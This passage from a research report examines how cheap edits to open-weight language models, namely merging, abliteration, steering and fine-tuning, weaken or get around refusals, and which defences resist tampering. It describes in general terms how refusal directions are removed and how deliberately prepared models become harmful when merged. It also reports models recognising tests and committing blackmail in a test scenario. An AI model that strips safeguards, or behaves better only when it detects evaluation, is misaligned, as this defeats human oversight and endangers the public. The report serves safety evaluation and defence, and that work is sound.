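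The effects of interpolation are the easiest to anticipate of any edit, since a tester can measure both original models and a few mixtures. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own base model. Adding more of the base model lowered the safety scores on a test of toxic text until they settled near the base model's level. Qwen's score on questions about hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62%, so mixing changed its knowledge much less than what it would write.

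The paper argues that such a mixture is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This fits the results for these two models but is too strong as a general rule. A mixture might lose some of the instruction-tuned version's restraint but keep its helpfulness, which the base model lacks.

### Side effects of removing refusals

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested the common description of abliteration as surgical, meaning that it removes refusals and changes nothing else. The test used a task that gives a model nothing to refuse, taken from a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. AI analysts write briefs about a company, other AI experts debate its prospects, and a model acting as research director bets on whether the share price will rise or fall.

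Fafuła saved the briefs and debates for 60 companies over 18 weeks and gave the same material to four models, five times each, which produced 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The models were Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and an edited copy of each published by huihui-ai.

The original models made 10,800 of these decisions and never refused, so the edit can't have revealed opinions that refusals had hidden. Any difference between a model and its copy is therefore a side effect. Weekly share price movements are close to random, and none of the models showed any skill at predicting them, so a consistent difference reflects inclination rather than ability.

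| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Expressions of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.24 percentage points | −42.0 percentage points |

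Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals, as Fafuła had predicted before collecting the data. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen. The market rose over most of the period, but each model and its edited copy were given the same material, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

The edit lowered Gemma's stated confidence and raised Qwen's, so someone who had measured its effect on Gemma would have guessed wrong about Qwen. Gemma's average fell only slightly, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. A loss of ability doesn't explain the changes, since Qwen and its edited copy followed the formatting instructions equally well.

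The result on optimism is the firmest. The result on doubt words is only exploratory, because Fafuła chose the list of words after the experiment had run. All the decisions came from one task, in Polish. Both edits came from one publisher, whose exact method isn't fully public and may have differed between the two model families. There was also no control edit that disturbed the weights by a similar amount but left refusals alone, so it is hard to tell whether removing refusals causes these changes or any comparable edit would.

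The packaging of an edited model can also make it behave differently from the original. The edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed, discarded that model's decisions and collected them again with the right template. An ordinary user might miss the error and use a model that differs from the original in both its weights and its prompt template.

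Standard benchmarks such as MMLU can also miss an edit's side effects. Another huihui-ai model, an edited copy of Qwen3.5-27B, has had about 216,000 downloads. In an independent comparison, it scored 83.8% on MMLU, against 84.4% for the original, a drop small enough to be noise. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that have popular but false answers, its score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% in one multiple-choice format and from 58.3% to 51.4% in another. The publisher calls the edit crude, so a more careful one might do less harm.

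### Why safety does not add up in a merge

Merging two safe models doesn't always give a safe model. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal is above 1, and a certain harmful request produces a signal of 1.5. Fine-tuning for mathematics happens to lower the signal by 0.3, and fine-tuning for French does the same. Each fine-tuned model has a signal of 1.2 and still refuses. Adding both task vectors to the original gives

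1.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.9

and the merged model complies. Both donors passed their tests because each had used up only part of the safety margin.

In real networks, two changes together can have an effect quite different from the sum of their separate effects. Song and Zheng's bound for averaging models doesn't rule this out, since it limits only the loss. Harmful requests are a tiny part of the text that developers usually use to measure loss, so a merged model could have nearly the same loss as its donors but refuse them far less often.

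Merging models can also preserve refusals but destroy the judgement of harm that should guide them. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One copy learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and graded 77.0% correctly. The other learned to refuse harmful requests written to get around safeguards, and refused 88.0% of them.

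Choudhary and colleagues then merged the copies with four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the harmful requests, but they graded at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts. A tester who counted only refusals of harmful requests would have missed both problems.

The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they barely conflicted. But refusal training had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as grading training had, so it dominated the merge. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on far fewer examples, the merged models from three of the four methods still lost the ability to grade. The experiment used one small model and combined the donors in equal shares, so it doesn't show how common this loss is.

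*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how ordinary merges turn out. The researchers made 120 merged models from three open-weight originals, adding either a harmless mathematics skill or the changes from a model altered to stop refusing. On a fixed list of 400 harmful prompts, adding mathematics to the Qwen and Llama models did not increase harmful answers. Mistral's refusals were weaker to begin with. It gave harmful answers to 48% of the prompts before merging, and either addition raised that share to between 51% and 65%. A merge recipe that looks safe with one model can therefore make another less safe.

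Qwen and Llama models with the mathematics skill both looked safe on the fixed prompts, but when Ma and colleagues used stronger attacks, the Qwen models gave harmful answers 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 22% to 24% for the Llama models. Much of Qwen's weakness was already present in the original model, so the merge was not the main cause, and the fixed prompts had been too easy a test for the original as well.

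Someone can also deliberately prepare models that look safe separately but become harmful when merged. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such merges gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time, compared with at most 24.0% for ordinary merges of the same models. A merged model therefore needs its own tests even if the donor models did well on theirs, especially when the donors come from strangers.

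### Testing a deliberately weakened copy

A developer can get closer to supporting the broadest claim with the worst-case testing that AISI recommends. The developer makes the most dangerous version of its own model that it can and tests that version. If even that version falls short of a dangerous level, whether users can remove the safeguards matters much less.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe OpenAI's attempt to do this for gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing,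 which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. They also trained it in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, with practice security challenges.

A model's refusals can hide how capable it is. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

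The copy trained for hacking barely improved. The original had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either area, and the company released it.

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, not the released file. Their training data was fairly limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Extensive fine-tuning is in most ways a harsher test than a cheap edit, because it can add skills as well as remove refusals. But it can't show the effect of merging the model with a specialised one published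 a year later.

This study contradicts Hadley's claim, as worded, that no major open-weight release has published such a test. OpenAI had removed its own model's refusals and published the results eleven months before his article appeared. A narrower version of his claim still holds, because OpenAI used further training rather than abliteration and did not test the final file. He also seems to be right about other developers, since Casper and colleagues knew of no other example.

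Testing an altered copy can also reveal more about the original. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of Llama 3 8B whose knowledge of dangerous biology had been suppressed by one of eight methods. They tried to recover the knowledge with specially designed prompts and by altering the model, including by fine-tuning. On 64 of the 65 versions, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt did.

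One of the eight methods cut the model's score on hazardous biology questions from 70% to 24%. The best prompt raised the score to 38%, while the best alteration to the model raised it to 71%. A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

Testing a model with prompts can establish only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, because nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings to bear several times the expected load. This suggests that tampering tests could be useful for closed models too, since altering a model may expose a weakness that some future prompt could exploit. AISI checked this with private attacks that the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of 65 versions of one fairly small model. The pattern is useful, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

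There is no agreed way to test how well a model's safeguards withstand editing. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many attacks and defences in one framework. It measures both how harmful and how useful an altered model is, so that a model that no longer works isn't counted as safe. Casper and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the settings the attacker chooses. They add that research has concentrated on fine-tuning, and that nobody has yet properly tested merging and several other edits against safeguards designed to resist tampering. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on tests the developers choose themselves.

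### The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, based on the model Moonshot was serving. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulation has no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

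The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models took full control of the target in 20 of the tasks on average, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Abliteration would therefore add little on these tasks, so the cyber results probably hold roughly for an abliterated copy.

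Much else about the published weights is unknown. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its cyber capability is based on ExploitBench alone. They didn't report on biology or chemistry, where refusals might matter more, or measure what further training or a merge could add. Size alone is unlikely to prevent editing, since Hadley cites work that removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

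Results from testing a company's service may not hold even for the unedited weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's service with the published weights running on another company's computers. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it did so in 4% of trials on Moonshot's service and 22% to 26% on the other company's computers. Its score on a test of honesty was 0.94 on Moonshot's service and 0.51 on the other set-up. Moonshot's filter also blocked most of the harmless prompts in one test, which a careless tester could have mistaken for refusals by the model. But the second set-up had no filter and did not let the model reason before answering, so the audit can't show which of these differences caused the change in behaviour.

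### Edits as audit tools

Auditors can use cheap edits to find things that ordinary tests miss. Most simply, they can remove a model's refusals before testing its capabilities, although Fafuła's results suggest that the edited copy may also differ from the original in other ways. An auditor can check for this by running both versions on tasks that neither refuses.

Steering might help with models that behave well because they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Kimi K3 does this too. Agarwal read 100 of its transcripts and judged that it had recognised the test in all of them.

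Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models. They derived a direction for test awareness from 16 pairs of prompts, taken from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues averaged the differences in activations, as for any steering vector. In each model's best layer, the direction distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations. It ranked one of each, chosen at random, correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

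An auditor might want to subtract this direction to see whether the model behaves worse when it no longer recognises the test, but there is still little evidence that this works. Heidari and colleagues tried steering on four of the models, and three of them mentioned tests more when steered towards the "test" side. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest rise was about 0.7 points for one of the three and 0.2 for another. Steering them away had no consistent effect, partly because they already seldom mentioned tests. The experiment measured what the models wrote about being in a test, not whether they became less honest or more harmful. Strong steering could also break a model, and one returned empty answers at some settings. Good behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave well outside a test.

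Extrapolating weights could help to expose rare behaviour, though this is more of an idea than an established method. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, the number of answers n that an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once comes from

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 30,000. Suppose the behaviour came from fine-tuning, and the auditor has the checkpoints from before and after. Setting a to 1.5 in the interpolation formula would exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. If that made the behaviour a hundred times more common, about 300 answers would be enough.

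The programming experiments by Zheng and colleagues give some reason to think this could work, since extrapolating beyond a trained copy continued the trends that separated it from the other copy. But their more extreme edits also produced new failures, so a fault in an exaggerated copy might come from the extrapolation itself. To check, the auditor would have to run the prompts that triggered the fault many times on the original.

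Ma and colleagues used abliterated copies to check merges. They subtracted the weights of an abliterated copy from those of its original to find which part of the weights the edit had changed, then measured how much a task vector overlapped with that part. Task vectors from the same kind of refusal removal overlapped strongly, while those for ordinary skills did not. A host could run this check before anyone merges the models, without sending any harmful prompts. Because the check misses other ways a merge can weaken safeguards, and doesn't detect whether the original's safeguards were already weak, Ma and colleagues recommend using it to decide which merges to test first.

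### What a pre-release report should state

A developer's report should identify the file it covers precisely enough for others to check that they have the same one. It should also specify whether the developer tested that file, an earlier checkpoint or a hosted service, and with which filters and reasoning settings.

Evaluators should report capability and refusal results separately, because the two carry over differently to edited copies. Abliteration removes refusals but adds no knowledge, so a capability score that refusals did not lower should stay roughly right for the edited copy, apart from side effects. The original model's refusal rate applies only to copies whose refusals are intact.

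To support the broadest claim, the developer would have to list the edits and training it tried, what they cost, how much general ability the altered copies kept, and the highest score any of them reached on tests of dangerous abilities. Outsiders can test a claim that no copy made for less than $100,000 exceeded a certain score. The claim needs a date, because every related model published later gives editors more to merge. Any rival models in the comparison should go through the same alterations.

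Experiments could also settle part of the dispute over whether to restrict model weights or release them openly. Researchers could take several models near the frontier, apply each kind of cheap edit, and measure dangerous capabilities before and after. They would need edits by several people, and control edits of similar size that leave safeguards alone. If edited copies never outperformed the original tested without refusals, one careful capability test could cover all the copies. If merging or steering often raised the scores, a test of the original would not be enough, and the case for withholding the weights of the most capable models would be stronger. Current evidence suggests that cheap edits seldom add much dangerous capability, but most of that evidence comes from models far smaller than Kimi K3.

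## Whether safeguards can be built to survive editing

If developers could build safeguards that survived editing, much of the dispute over open release would disappear. Hadley would have the model he asks for, one whose refusals nobody can remove without ruining its abilities. Supporters of open release could keep its benefits without having to argue that the added harm is small, and hosts would have fewer dangerous copies to police. If developers can't build such safeguards, they have to assume that somebody will get a published model to do anything it can do.

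A safeguard's tamper resistance is the degree to which it survives deliberate changes to the model's weights. Some methods protect the model's refusals by making them harder to locate or by training the model against simulated edits. Others target dangerous knowledge, by suppressing it after training or by keeping it out of training altogether.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Abliteration works because refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, or on a few, so an obvious defence is to spread refusal across more of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) links this compact signal to most refusals being short and alike. It describes training models on longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and a brief ethical reason. After abliteration, three small models trained this way still had refusal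 scores of 91 to 97 out of 100, while ordinary models' scores fell sharply. The edit also reduced the general ability of two of the three, lowering their MMLU scores by about five points.

Another option is to disguise the refusal direction, which an editor finds by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and corrected later parts of the model so that it behaved as before. After abliteration, the protected Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unprotected version. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points but lost more of its usefulness.

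Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train a model until its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. They measure the overlap with

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

where the variance is a measure of how spread out each group is. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 1. The separability is 16/2 = 8, and the direction is easy to find. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 3, the separability falls to 0.04/2 = 0.02, and comparing the averages reveals almost nothing. The training also rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so its refusals must come to depend on something that the edit doesn't touch.

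Brugere and colleagues compared their method, INSEP, with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the average harm score under attack was about 0.50 out of 1 without any defence and 0.08 with INSEP. When they counted usefulness as well as harm, each of the other six defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. One of the six almost eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama model, but that model also refused 86% of harmless test requests.

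These results come from INSEP's developers, who did not test it against fine-tuning or against an editor who adapts the direction search to the protected model. They claim only that INSEP makes the safeguards harder to remove.

If ordinary safety training were making models harder to abliterate, newer models should resist it better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release from each of four model families, along with a pair of smaller models. After edits that rely on refusal directions, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than their predecessors and 37 points more. Only the increase in the OLMo family was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. With another class of editing method, the range was from 26 points less refusal to 34 points more. Young concludes that resistance depended on the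 pair of models, the method and the editor's budget, so a model's newness alone is no reason to trust its refusals.

### Training against simulated tampering

A more general approach is to attack the model while training it. The developer tampers with a copy, or disturbs its activations, and checks whether it has become harmful. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats this many times. The aim is to find weights W that make the following total as low as possible:

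ordinary loss of W + k × (harmfulness of W after a simulated attack)

The number k sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

The second term covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods each train against a narrow class of them. ReFAT, for example, simulates refusal removal during training. Young cites a result in which it cut the success rate of that kind of attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. But when Brugere and colleagues applied ReFAT to eight models and tried a wider range of attacks, five of the models did worse overall than with no defence. Brugere and colleagues have a competing method, so a neutral comparison would be useful.

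Defences have often proved weaker than claimed when other people tested them. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Outside testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* made all 21 models it tested much more harmful, including five with added defences, while none lost more than a tenth of its score on a general test. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) also found published fine-tuning defences weak.

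Most of these defences come late, so they have to hold back abilities that are already in the weights.

### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In a common method called RMU, the developer trains the model until its activations for text about the dangerous subject look random, while keeping its activations for other text close to their original values. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values. After either kind of training, a model may fail to answer a dangerous question even when it doesn't refuse.

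Che and colleagues altered such models and found that the knowledge was often still recoverable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard without intending to or noticing.

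Casper and colleagues suggest that methods applied after training may have fundamental limits. They also describe attempts to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs, such as a wrong procedure for making something harmful. O'Brien and colleagues tried a version of this by mixing biology papers, rewritten to be incorrect, into late training. This did not clearly work better than leaving the real papers out, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology questions, perhaps because the models still learned to recognise the subject from the false papers.

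### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model that never learns a subject is harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed terms associated with biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two. In the strictest version, they dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

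The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about hazardous biology, they scored no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on unrelated text brought the knowledge back in models protected by circuit breaking, but not in the filtered models.

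The side effects were small on these tests, but the tests were fairly narrow. The filter discarded many harmless documents, which might matter for work that standard benchmarks don't cover. The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half the questions on a four-choice test of hazardous biology.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A user who already has the document could read it themselves, so this weakness matters more if the model can search the web, select the right papers and piece together an answer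 that the user couldn't. Human experts search better than novices, and a model that knows a subject may have the same advantage over one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested this in large models.

Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. It seems to work for whole scientific fields, where the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so it is most promising against biological weapons. Casper and colleagues report that it does not produce lasting safeguards against toxic language or willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. They are unsure whether it could work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Filtering may therefore do little about cyberattacks or encouragement to violence.

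### Replications and larger trials

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a reason not to expect too much from filtering. The company reduced the amount of biology in the model's training data, which it had not done for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. It expected this to make gpt-oss worse at biology, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well as its general ability would predict. OpenAI hasn't said how much it removed, so its filter may have been milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may also need stricter filtering, because they can learn more from what gets through.

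Trials in 2026 support the finding that filtering works, and suggest that it works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Restoring the model's medical performance took 13 times as much fine-tuning as it did after the unlearning method RMU. The researchers could still train the model to refuse medical questions, although earlier work had suggested that a model needs to know a harmful subject to recognise it.

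Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect of filtering grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. They also cite a July 2026 paper by Roland and colleagues, which found that filtering affected larger language models more strongly, up to 5 billion parameters.

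Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model that also had suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. Suppression did some damage to the models' ability in the neighbouring field of biology and little to their general ability.

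Both amounts are tiny, however. At six operations per weight for each token, training the billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. The token counts aren't comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues judged recovery by the model's answers to questions rather than by how well it predicted text. But they do show that a large multiple of a small amount of training can still be small.

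Nobody yet knows how much fine-tuning it would take to undo filtering in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The difference may come partly from how the models were trained, since Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of data. All the 2026 trials used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those.

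Filtering has a clear advantage against cheap edits, since abliteration and steering shouldn't be able to supply facts a model never learned. Merging is the likely exception, because an editor could combine the filtered model with a related model that someone else has trained on the missing subject. None of these filtering trials tested merging.

### Raising the cost and preventing the edit

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can therefore only make the work harder, and the question is how much harder it needs to be. They note that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. If the same number of tokens were enough for a 70-billion-parameter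 model, the cost would be about ten times higher, which a hobbyist could still afford.

Data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text from a research project that cost over $200,000, a total that includes its test questions. They think collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble.

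These costs would be a strong deterrent if every misuser had to pay them. A self-radicalised individual is unlikely to spend $10,000 on altering a model. But one person can pay once and publish the result, and everyone else can then download it for nothing. Suppose N people have the skill and money to defeat a safeguard, and each independently has a chance p of doing so and publishing the edited copy. The chance that at least one of them does is

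1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 1,000 such people and a p of 0.5%, the chance is about 99%. If a better safeguard halves p, the chance is still 92%. If the safeguard is so hard to defeat that only 50 people could do it, the chance falls to about 22%. Making a safeguard modestly harder to defeat therefore achieves very little, and a safeguard starts to protect the public only when very few people both can and want to defeat it.

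Refusals do badly by this standard. Thousands of edited copies are already online, and many people have innocent reasons to make one, such as annoyance at needless refusals. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model does better, because few hobbyists want a model that knows more about pathogens, and a person who had paid for the data to build a weapon would have good reason to keep the model private. But a well-meaning university group might still train a filtered model on virology papers to help with vaccine research, and release it for other scientists to use.

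A costly edit would also make takedowns more useful, because people could no longer remake a deleted model in minutes. If remaking it cost $100,000, a host that quickly removed the first copy might keep the model from most people, unless someone had already saved it.

How expensive a safeguard must be to defeat also depends on what other models people can already download. If no comparable model is available and training one would cost many millions of dollars, a safeguard that costs $1 million to defeat could be nearly as good as a permanent one.

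### A test that would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would compare two versions of a capable model that differ only in their safeguards. For data filtering, this means pretraining the model twice, which is expensive but makes the comparison fair. The developer would give the protected version to several independent teams with budgets of, say, $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The teams could use any method, including merging the model with public ones and giving it web access. They would have to collect their own training data, because supplying a dataset would leave out what may be the largest expense.

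The organisers could score each attempt by how much of the lost dangerous capability it restored:

recovery = (altered copy − protected version) / (unprotected version − protected version)

If the protected version scores 30% on a dangerous task, the unprotected one 70% and an altered copy 60%, the recovery is 75%, because the copy has regained 30 of the 40 percentage points between the two versions. An attempt would count only if the copy kept most of its general ability. For safeguards based on refusals, the organisers would also measure harmful answers, since the dangerous knowledge would be in the model from the start.

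If even one team removed the safeguard cheaply, that would show the safeguard doesn't last, because the team could have published its copy. If every team failed, including those with $1 million, the developer would have a good reason to publish the weights but no guarantee, since someone might invent a better method later. The contest should therefore run for perhaps a year. Few developers would hold back a new model for that long, so they would probably have to run the contest on an older one and then judge whether the same safeguard would hold in a more capable model.

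## Whether an edited model can be traced to its sources

People can edit a published model and pass on the result, so it helps to be able to trace an edited copy to its source. Suppose researchers discover that a popular open-weight model gives dangerous advice about a certain drug. Auditors would want a list of the models derived from it, because many will have inherited the fault. A hospital choosing a model would want to know whether its candidate is on that list, and whether the original's licence allows the hospital's intended use. Licensors need evidence that someone used their model to enforce their terms. Meta, for example, requires products that use Llama 3 to acknowledge it, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). If a licensor and an alleged user disagree about whether one model descends from another,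 a court may have to decide, and a regulator faces the same question whenever a rule covers a model's derivatives.

The methods an investigator can use depend on what they can access. Someone with the weights of both the edited model and its suspected source can compare them directly, while a customer of an inference provider has only the edited model's answers.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights file, anyone can check whether their copy is identical. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and other people check the signature with a matching public key.

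These hash checks catch any change to the file, but a mismatch doesn't show how large the change is or what it does. Altering one weight out of 70 billion by a millionth breaks the match, as do abliteration and harmless repackaging. Many people download compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with the full version. On a scale where 1 means that the weights point in identical directions, the two scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A hash check would have found a mismatch in both cases.

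Hashes also can't detect run-time steering, which leaves the file unchanged. A customer of an inference provider can't compute a hash. The provider could publish one, but the customer would have to trust that the service runs the hashed file.

### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model theirs came from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site named a parent. Some of the rest have no parent to name, but the site's record of which models came from which clearly has large gaps.

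Probably about a third of models have no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that 33% had no card. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) puts the share at just over 31% for March 2025. Horwitz and colleagues give higher figures, over 60% in one passage and over 50% in another. Even when a model has a card, it may contain very little, and the shortest that Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long.

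Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. When a parent and its child both had model cards, the child's was about half as long on average. About 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Licences also change between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues found a different licence in 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links they examined. Most of these changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for instance, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

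A changed licence label isn't always a breach, because a model's owner may release a new version on more permissive terms. But these figures cover only uploaders who declared a parent model, and people who hide a model's origin may well be less careful about its licence.

Licence terms get lost again when people build software on the models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software projects kept the obligations of the AI-specific licences on the models they used. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chains it followed from dataset to model to application dropped at least one category of licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face that label their releases as permissive, and 12 had not included the licence text with any of those releases. A buyer therefore needs to find the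 original model and read its terms, which is difficult if the uploader hasn't named it.

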